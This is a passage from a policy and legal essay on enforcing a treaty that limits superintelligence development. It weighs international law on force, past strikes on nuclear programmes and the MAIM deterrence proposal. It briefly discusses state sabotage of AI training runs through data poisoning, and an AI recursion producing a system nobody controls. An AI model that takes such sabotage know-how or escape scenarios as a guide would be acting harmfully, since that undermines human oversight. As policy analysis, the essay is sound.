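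By then the United States had bombed Syria twice over chemical attacks without the Council's permission, alone in 2017 and with Britain and France in 2018. The milder treaty had not prevented the use of force, and the attackers had to look elsewhere for a justification. Only Britain published a detailed one under international law. This somewhat supports the MIRI drafters' view that a treaty is better with rules on force than without them, though their rules would help only if governments accepted them as law.

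### The ban on force

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, summarise the exceptions in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. A state may use force on another's territory with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authorisation under Chapter VII, or in self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack. The Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty, so the members of an AI agreement could not add another exception.

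The ban on force also covers threats, so the draft's explicit wording may itself be a legal problem. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is illegal if using it would be. If bombing a holdout's data centre is unlawful, a treaty that announces the bombing in advance might be unlawful too, even if nobody carries it out.

A state that has not joined the treaty breaks no existing rule by training a superintelligence. Treaties bind only the states that accept them, and the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that international law does not limit a state's armaments unless the state has agreed to the limit. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that the law therefore leaves the development of disruptive military technology to contractors and military commands, and he wants rules that apply before a war begins.

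Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. New rules might make a training run illegal, but a state may not bomb another simply for breaking them.

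### Osirak and the standard of imminence

Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may defend itself before an attack occurs. Their usual standard comes from the *Caroline* case of 1837, in which British forces burned an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Lawyers call an attack that meets this standard pre-emptive. The law firm ARROWS explains in *Predictive defense systems and pre-emptive strikes under international law* that lawyers distinguish such an attack from preventive war, which is aimed at a danger that is not yet imminent.

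On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said that Iraq would use it to make nuclear bombs, and that an attack after it started running would have spread radioactive material. Twelve days later the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, strongly condemning the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council also recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to put its own nuclear sites under international inspection, but it imposed no sanctions.

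An attack on a data centre would raise many of the same issues, since the chips could have a peaceful use and the attacker would argue that the threat could not be stopped later. Iraq, however, belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors had not reported a violation. A coalition with proof of a forbidden training run would have a better case, at least against a member of the AI treaty.

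Governments also condemned the raid for different reasons. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said the United States considered it illegal only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. The draft's requirement to try diplomacy and sanctions first would satisfy that objection but not Britain's, which was that Iraq had not attacked Israel and that there was "no instant or overwhelming necessity for self-defence".

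A few lawyers defended Israel. Anthony D'Amato, an American, pointed out that the Charter bans force against a state's "territorial integrity or political independence", and argued that a brief raid which took no territory violated neither. Article XII's limits on the aims of force would fit this reading well. But most lawyers reject that reading, and the International Court of Justice rejected a similar British argument in 1949, after the Royal Navy swept mines in Albanian waters without permission.

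Governments have since become more tolerant of such attacks, or at least quieter about them. When Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, the Security Council did not respond. In a study of the conflict between Iran and Israel, Senaratne and Mahingoda argue that states have expanded self-defence from a narrow exception into a broad doctrine of preventive force. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes a new norm in which the United States no longer seriously tries to fit its military operations within the law.

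Scher and colleagues cite several operations of this kind as precedents, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges; the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These cases show that governments sometimes use force against weapons programmes, but they are poor evidence that the law permits it. No government has admitted responsibility for Stuxnet, and Russia and China condemned the 1998 bombing as unauthorised.

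### Whether a training run can be an armed attack

Corn and Jensen concluded that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were writing about ordinary competition in AI, not a system that might kill everyone, but the usual legal test would probably lead to the same conclusion about a superintelligence in training.

The best-known version of that test for computers is in the Tallinn Manual, a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations. According to *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (2017), most of these lawyers thought that an armed attack was defined by its scale and effects, such as killing people or destroying property, and did not require a conventional weapon. A training run uses electricity and produces a file, but has no such effects while it is going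 on. Its owner probably does not intend to attack anybody and expects to keep the system under control.

The best argument on the other side is that force may be lawful when it is the last chance to prevent an attack. ARROWS describes the core of imminence as a window for self-defence that is about to close. The American and British governments have said in the past decade that imminence depends partly on how much harm an attack would do and whether there will be another opportunity to prevent it. If nobody could stop a superintelligence once it existed, the last opportunity would come during training or earlier. But the two governments developed this position for terrorist groups that were already trying to kill people.

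Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, would relax the standard further by letting AI systems with physical bodies authorise self-defence against grave threats that are not yet imminent. They call their position highly provocative. But it still concerns threats to use force, and a laboratory trying to build a useful product has made no such threat.

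The law of self-defence does not easily accommodate arguments based on the size of the danger. Suppose a training run has a 5% chance of producing a superintelligence, which would then have a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people. The combined risk is 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths, about twice the toll of the First World War. A government could reasonably think that this justified bombing an empty building. The *Caroline* standard, however, requires an imminent attack, and a 0.5% risk of catastrophe does not meet that requirement.

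Article XII avoids this difficulty by changing what has to be imminent. The *Caroline* standard requires an imminent attack, but under the draft it is enough that a state is about to begin activities aimed at superintelligence, even if those activities might be years from success. The draft calls the use of force in such cases pre-emptive, but by the usual definition it is preventive.

International law makes some allowance for a state's survival. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using them would be illegal in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" that threatened a state's existence. A government convinced that superintelligence meant extinction could argue that it faced such a circumstance, but it would be asking other states to accept a claim that the government building the system denied.

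Another doctrine, the plea of necessity, suits an accident better because it does not require an attacker. In 1967 British aircraft bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker outside British waters, to burn off oil that was polluting the coast, and no government protested. A runaway AI is more like an oil spill than an invasion, but the *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned ship at sea, and international lawyers do not accept necessity as an excuse for aggression against another country.

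### What members would have agreed to

A state that joined the agreement would be in a weaker legal position than a holdout, because it had accepted the limits and Article XII.

| Legal basis for acting | Against a member | Against a holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Arguable, through the treaty | None |
| Countermeasures without force | Available after a breach | Only if it breaks some other rule |
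| Self-defence | Doubtful before an attack is imminent | Doubtful before an attack is imminent |
| Security Council authorisation | Available | Available |

Some states have already consented to force in advance. The African Union's founding treaty gives the union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, though it has never used this power against a government's wishes. A government that resists an attack no longer consents to it, and lawyers disagree about whether its earlier consent still counts.

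Cyprus is a warning about how states might use such a clause. A 1960 treaty let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take action if they could not agree on a joint response, but only with the sole aim of restoring the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military government, and Turkish troops are still there. The MIRI draft forbids permanent occupation more clearly, but it too lets the attacker judge when the threat has ended.

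If an attack on a holdout were illegal, the holdout could lawfully fight back, and other states could lawfully help it. The members' promise not to retaliate would not bind the holdout or the states helping it.

Any attack would also have to obey the laws of war, which allow attacks only on military targets and forbid those expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Under Article XII, members are to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", a looser standard. Commercial data centres are not automatically military targets, and some also store hospital records or process payments.

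### Sabotage below the threshold of force

Sabotage that breaks nothing physical would be easier to justify. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, in which an intruder corrupts a model's training data, is unlikely to count as a use of force, so the attacker would not need to claim self-defence. Stuxnet is a less clear case because it destroyed machinery, and many lawyers regard it as a use of force. By the same reasoning, an operation that corrupted a half-trained model would be legally safer than one that burned out the chips.

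Sabotage can still be illegal intervention if it coerces a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen think that whether sabotage is coercive depends on the result the saboteur wants, and that a carefully designed operation could avoid coercion. Avoiding coercion would be difficult under Article XII. An operation that only slowed a rival down might not be coercive, but one meant to make a government give up its project looks like coercion.

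*Cyber Warfare* (2019) describes the Tallinn Manual's rule that a state injured by another's illegal act may respond with proportionate countermeasures, including cyber operations. These countermeasures may be otherwise unlawful, as long as they do not involve force. A member that started a forbidden training run would have broken the treaty, so the rest of the coalition could probably sabotage the run lawfully. This seems to be the most useful legal power an agreement would create, and it does not depend on Article XII.

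The law is less settled for holdouts. According to an article in Lawfare, the United States has avoided saying whether breaking into another state's computers violates its sovereignty, and Britain does not accept that international law yet has a rule saying it does. These positions would make it easier for both governments to justify intrusions into a holdout's data centre, but they also leave the two countries' own AI companies with little legal protection against foreign intruders.

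### Authorisation by the Security Council

The most secure legal basis for force against a holdout would be a Security Council resolution under Chapter VII. The Council needs only to determine that there is a threat to the peace, even if no armed attack is imminent. *Internet Attacks* points out that this is a lower threshold than self-defence. The Council treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as such a threat in Resolution 1540, which binds every state. It could do the same for superintelligence, which would legally oblige holdouts to obey the limits.

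One weakness of this route is that the Security Council can be slow to act. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the Council did not authorise force until 29 November, nearly four months later, even though the violation was obvious and Iraq had few allies. A hundred thousand H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about the same time.

The website's version says that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law" and expect experts to revise their text. Experts could add a plan to seek a UN Security Council resolution when the agreement took effect. The resolution would adopt the agreement's limits for all states and authorise member states to use force under defined conditions. China and the United States would already have agreed to the limits, so they would need to persuade the other three permanent members and enough of the elected ones. Any permanent member could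 veto the resolution or, once it had passed, its repeal. The Council would therefore need to give the authorisation an expiry date, or a government could still use it to justify air strikes decades later.

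## Whether attacks on weapons programmes have stopped them

The Security Council could make an attack on a data centre legal, but the attack would also have to stop the project. Governments have bombed and sabotaged other countries' nuclear programmes since 1942. The results of those attacks are the best available guide to *s*, the term in the earlier formula for the chance that a response works.

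### Sixteen attacks on nuclear sites

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime strikes were less effective because the attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were.

The more encouraging result rests on very few cases. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) count only two peacetime strikes since 1941. Israel carried out both, against Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. Researchers still disagree about whether the Osirak raid did more good than harm.

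Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to building a bomb, when international law is least likely to permit an attack. Similarly, enforcers of an AI agreement could do the most damage to a project by bombing a half-built data centre, but at that stage they would have the least evidence of what it was for.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examines when states attack nuclear programmes, using every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a country struck another's nuclear sites or seriously considered it. Attacks were more likely when the attacker thought the other state might use the bomb or behave aggressively, and the prospect of retaliation or condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. Other researchers later reran the analysis in the published version, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), and got the same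 estimate for the effect of past violent conflict, which confirms the arithmetic but does not test the data.

Some cases don't fit the finding about condemnation. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, then called it off at the last minute, partly because Indian officials feared what other governments would say. For similar reasons, George W. Bush refused an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor.

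Every country whose nuclear sites were bombed before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, and most of the attackers were already at war with their target. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear plants in the early 1950s. If MIRI is right, a superintelligence built by an ally would be as dangerous as one built by an enemy. But judging by this record, a coalition would be far less willing to attack an ally, so *r*, the chance of a response, might be close to zero for some holdouts.

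### Two readings of Osirak

Supporters of the 1981 raid point out that it took less than two minutes, killed no Israelis and left Iraq without a bomb when it fought an American-led coalition ten years later. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said the raid delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. Jeremy Tamsett offers the best defence of the raid. He argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which brought engineering and supply problems that Iraq could not solve.

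Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that the Osiraq reactor could have produced a bomb soon. Tamsett assumed it could make 25 kg of plutonium a year, but at the time the Israelis estimated 8 kg, the French 4 kg, the Iraqis 2 kg and the CIA about 1 kg. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs 5 kg, so at 2 kg a year one bomb would have taken two and a half years. Iraq would also have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times without the French technicians on site noticing. If they had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

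After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, to work on a secret weapons programme. By Reiter's figures, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and "learn how to deceive them". Inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins while the weapons work continued elsewhere.

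Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, concludes that the raid triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb.

Reiter says that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, which would mean the raid expanded a weapons programme rather than started one. But Reiter's source is Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom several former colleagues and inspectors accuse of exaggerating. Braut-Hegghammer's account seems the most reliable.

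Nobody can know what Iraq would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. The raid probably delayed Iraq, but Iraq lost its programme in 1991 mainly because it had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would otherwise have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

### Inspectors and bombs in Iraq

When the 1991 air campaign against Iraq began, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty. Many bombs missed, and some plants survived because the United States did not know about them.

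Under the ceasefire, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq and destroy what they found. In 1992 they demolished al-Atheer, a weapons design centre that the bombing had left largely intact, and by early 1994 they had removed the last of Iraq's weapons-grade uranium. They also supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. The inspectors eliminated much more than the bombing had, though they worked in a defeated country under heavy sanctions and the threat of further strikes. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. Fuhrmann judges that the strike significantly set back one of Iraq's enrichment methods.

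Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors in October 1998. On 16 December, after the inspectors had left, the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign meant to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes. Fuhrmann could identify only one target that mattered to the nuclear programme, a plant containing machine tools for making centrifuges.

The inspectors did not return for almost four years, partly because of the bombing and partly because Iraq had already blocked most of their work. This left Western governments without their best source of information. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, largely to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

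### Syria

Israel's clearest success was in Syria. In September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar, built with North Korean help and not yet running. Syria bulldozed the ruins, did not retaliate and is not known to have tried again. Israel kept quiet about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to ignore.

Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, argued that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme after an Israeli strike. The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* rejects this because of what Iraq did in the 1980s. Yadlin's claim is stronger for Syria, though the civil war that began there in 2011 would have made building a second reactor very difficult anyway.

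### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet computer worm attacked the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. It made them spin too fast and then slowed them almost to a stop, while showing the operators recorded readings from normal operation. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran had to replace about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

Estimates of how long the Stuxnet worm delayed Iran's enrichment programme range from almost nothing to about two years. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010, the year security researchers discovered the worm, and by 2013 the country had about 19,000 centrifuges. The 2015 nuclear agreement curbed the programme far more. Iran put about two-thirds of its centrifuges in storage and gave up 98% of its enriched uranium. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but economic sanctions probably mattered more.

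### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. According to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had seen no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme, but it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. Enriching it to the roughly 90% needed for weapons is a short further step, and by the IAEA's measure the stock was enough for ten bombs.

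Most of the uranium seems to have survived. The IAEA and Western governments believed so on the eve of a second war in February 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. It is mostly gas, held in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. American intelligence agencies reportedly think Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening.

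The IAEA said in its report of 1 September 2026 that it cannot establish the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Even a small missing share matters, because a tenth of the uranium would be enough for one bomb.

Iran may also have another enrichment plant, which it declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have still not seen it. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

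Iran's cooperation with the inspectors declined in stages. Its parliament voted to suspend cooperation on 25 June 2025, though UN News (2025) notes that this did not change Iran's treaty obligations. In September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on how to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites, according to the IAEA's statement to its board (2025). The board then passed a critical resolution, and Iran ended the September agreement (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter.

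The second war began on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), eight months after the first ended, and the attackers hit nuclear sites again. In October, after seven months of war, Vice President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity. By mid-November, Trump was insisting he did not need a deal, and Iranian officials were refusing to send uranium abroad (International Business Times, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant*, 2026).

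Experts mostly agree that the strikes slowed Iran's nuclear programme, but they disagree about how much capability is left. Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert interviewed in *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), thinks they delayed the programme significantly, though Iran has the resources to rebuild. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations believes the capability is "largely still there". The delay is hard to measure because inspectors have no access. It is also unclear whether Iran's leaders have decided to build a bomb.

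As of mid-November 2026, Iran was still in the NPT. In September a member of parliament proposed leaving, and in late October the chairman of the national security committee said the plan was legally ready if the country had the will, according to the Chinese site Huanqiu (2026). Another member of that committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, had said that senior officials had ruled out withdrawal, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (2026). In November a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a serious national demand, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

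### When attacks work

The successful attacks hit programmes that depended on one known site and on equipment that was hard to replace. During the Second World War, the Allies attacked a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A British commando raid failed in 1942, and hundreds of bombs dropped in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. When Germany gave up on the plant and tried to ship the heavy water home, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it. The Allies succeeded because they kept attacking and Germany had no good alternative supply.

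| Target | Main sites | Could the owner rebuild alone? | Later attacks or inspections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 1942–44 | One | Not easily | Repeated attacks | Germany lost most of its heavy water |
| Iraq, 1981 | One | No, France declined to rebuild | Inspections of declared sites only | Iraq took a slower route in secret |
| Iraq, 1991 | More than twenty, mostly unknown | Partly | Seven years of intrusive inspections | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
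| Syria, 2007 | One | No | None | No known second attempt |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Three known plants and one unlocated | Largely | Second campaign after eight months | Damaged plants, missing uranium |

Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that an attack on Iran would work poorly, because its sites were scattered, some might be secret, and it had enough trained people to rebuild. They also thought an attack was unlikely, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. The two countries exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, and Iran's nuclear sites were bombed a year later. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that past violence makes attacks more likely.

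Retaliation also matters, because a government that expects it to be severe may not strike a second time. Syria did not retaliate, but the war with Iran has lasted for months, and attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz were continuing in November 2026. The fighting has also endangered nuclear sites in other countries. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, forcing the plant to use diesel generators, according to the IAEA's statement to its board (2026).

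*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. One that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more reason to want a deterrent, so an attack may speed up its programme. If the same is true of AI, force would work best on countries with few chips and little expertise, which are also the ones that export controls can most easily stop.

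### How a data centre differs from a nuclear plant

A big data centre is an easier target than an enrichment plant under a mountain. A hundred thousand H100s and their cooling use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, and the buildings are visible from space. An attacker would not need to hit the chips. It could destroy the transformers that connect the site to the grid, and new ones might take two years or more to arrive. Until then, the owner could use the chips only if it had generators or could move them to another site. A first strike on a known site would therefore probably succeed.

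The delay would be shorter if the owner had kept a copy of its work. Developers regularly save the partly trained weights during a training run so that they can resume after a breakdown. Suppose a country loses all its chips halfway through a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 100,000 H100s, with about 145 days left at the speed assumed earlier, and needs a year to replace them with equally fast ones. It would finish about 510 days after the loss if a saved copy survived, or about 655 days after if it had to start again.

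| What the attack destroys | Days to finish afterwards | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|
| Half the chips | 290 | 145 |
| Half the chips and every saved copy | 580 | 435 |
| All the chips | 510 | 365 |
| All the chips and every saved copy | 655 | 510 |

Destroying the saved copies of the model's weights adds months to the delay, but the attacker would have to find all of them. Iran's uranium was hard to destroy because Iran could store it in small cylinders underground. Weights are even harder to destroy because their owner can keep copies in several countries. Once training is finished, bombing the data centre can limit how many copies of the AI the owner runs there, but it can't eliminate the AI.

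Sabotage would have similar limits. If an intruder corrupted a training run and the developer noticed after 30 days, it could go back to a saved copy of the model from before the attack. It would lose those 30 days and the time spent finding the fault. It might lose more if it no longer trusted its computers. A saboteur who stayed hidden could keep the project failing for much longer.

After an attack, researchers would still know how to train the system and could work elsewhere, as Iraq's scientists did after Osirak. If, during the year without chips, they found a way to train it with a third of the computation, the country could replace only a third of its chips, start the run again and finish it as quickly as it could have before the attack. Continued research would therefore shorten the delay from an attack, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon changes little from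 year to year.

The need to replace destroyed chips could make the delay longer, depending on who sells them. After the 1981 strike on Osirak, France declined to rebuild the reactor, and Iraq could not build one like it itself. A holdout that lost its AI chips would be in the same position if the coalition controlled the supply, and might need many years to recover. If it could buy more from a smuggler or from a great power outside the agreement, it might need only months. An air strike on an AI project would therefore achieve much more with a working embargo in place.

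The coalition would also have to be ready to strike again. If each attack delayed a determined holdout by about a year, a twenty-year ban could require twenty attacks, and the later targets would be harder to find. Suppose the coalition always strikes when it detects a project, and each strike has a 90% chance of stopping the project. With inspectors in the country and a 95% chance of detection, the coalition would stop the project about 86% of the time. If the first strike ended inspections and the chance of detection fell to 40%, the coalition would stop the next attempt only 36% of the time.

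### Deterring others or teaching them to hide

The case for an attack may depend more on deterring other governments than on its effect on the target. Matthew Kroenig, an American security strategist, argued after the June 2025 strikes that leaders everywhere would now have to expect "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon" if they started an illegal nuclear weapons programme. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* quotes his argument and rejects it.

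Kroenig's claim is hard to test because a government that quietly drops its plans leaves no evidence. The same is true of the countries deterred by the threat of sanctions. Libya gave up its nuclear programme nine months after the invasion of Iraq, and some people credit the war, but Libya had been seeking a deal with the United States for years.

There is more evidence that attacks lead states to hide their weapons programmes. Reiter writes that after 1981, Iraq, Iran and North Korea all set out to disperse and conceal their nuclear sites. Iraq asked the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, for help. KGB advisers taught the Iraqis to disguise factories and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the structure standing, so that it could be repaired quickly.

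Iran's behaviour since 2025 suggests that an attack can leave a state afraid to quit the NPT but still unwilling to readmit inspectors. Ardestani, a member of Iran's parliament, expected Iran to stay in the treaty. He thought it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even discussing withdrawal could harm the country. Fear of the consequences may be keeping Iran in the treaty, but Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring means blaming the victim (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The argument is convenient for a government with something to hide, but other governments may still find it persuasive.

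The most damaging lesson for an AI agreement would be that inspections don't protect a country from attack. Osirak was under inspection when Israel bombed it, and the IAEA had access to all of Iran's declared sites until the day the bombing began. North Korea expelled its inspectors and built the bomb, and it has not been attacked. A government deciding whether to register its chips and admit inspectors would want to know that it was not giving its enemies a list of targets. Article XII of the MIRI draft offers some assurance to a country that keeps the rules, but it lets each member judge the evidence for itself.

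## Enforcing limits against nuclear-armed great powers

None of the governments that lost nuclear sites to foreign bombs or saboteurs could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia, with roughly 5,000 warheads each, and China, with about 600, could. American and Chinese companies also build the most capable AI systems, so the two states best able to break a limit on AI are among those that other states would least want to attack. Russia has far fewer AI chips than either country, and export controls could keep its supply low, but its arsenal would deter attacks on any forbidden project it managed to start.

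### The Baruch Plan

Diplomats first faced this problem in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch, President Harry Truman's delegate, presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a weapon, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and said that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it.

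Baruch added the punishment himself. He had started from a State Department report, overseen by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, that relied on warning instead. It proposed spreading nuclear plants among many countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would notice and still have plants of their own. Acheson opposed Baruch's changes. He thought punishing a great power meant going to war with it, whatever the voting rules were.

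Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out inspections. He also rejected any change to the veto. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

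The quarrel over the veto was only one cause of the failure. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the plan would have required him to stop it and admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. He would probably have refused even without the punishment clause. But if he had signed and then cheated, Acheson's objection would still have applied. Other governments could have voted to punish the Soviet Union, but enforcing that decision would have required fighting the Red Army.

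### Vetoes in the Security Council and the MIRI draft

The UN Charter still contains the veto that Baruch wanted to restrict. A permanent member must abstain when the Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but it may vote on sanctions and force, so it can block any enforcement against itself. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion that eleven of the fifteen members supported. The General Assembly condemned the invasion a week later by 141 votes to 5, but it can only make recommendations.

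The unanimity rule in the MIRI draft (Scher et al.) creates the same weakness. Article III applies the rule to every "proactive" decision, which would include approving a challenge inspection, and makes no exception for an accused member. If the United States suspected China of hiding a cluster of chips, the Council could not send inspectors unless China voted to allow it. Each member can also veto the decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, which can order a pause in a worrying training run.

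Either government's inspectors can stop a declared training run in the monitored band before it begins, so the vetoes favour caution for declared activity. The technical body's director can also tighten a computation limit immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The rules favour the violator when activity is undeclared, because nobody can respond until the Council agrees.

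The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses this default. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under a similar rule, neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. The accused country could still refuse to let inspectors in, but it would then be openly breaching the agreement. Such a rule may still go unused, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

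Baruch wanted to remove the veto over collective action to punish violators. The MIRI draft keeps the veto but lets any member use force on its own judgement. Under both plans, enforcing the limits against a nuclear power eventually requires a government to decide whether to attack it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think great powers would make that decision even without a treaty. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each great power threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the others through AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restated the argument and answered its critics.

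*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with the only superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone could copy them, and might even find a way to disarm a nuclear power. Rivals could not rely on its promise to behave well, so they would see the project as a threat to their survival. A small lead could become decisive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The same process could also produce a system that nobody controls, which would alarm even the leading state's allies.

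Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals could act on this fear. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. Intelligence services already routinely spy on each other's technology and prepare cyberattacks, so they would need little persuading to act.

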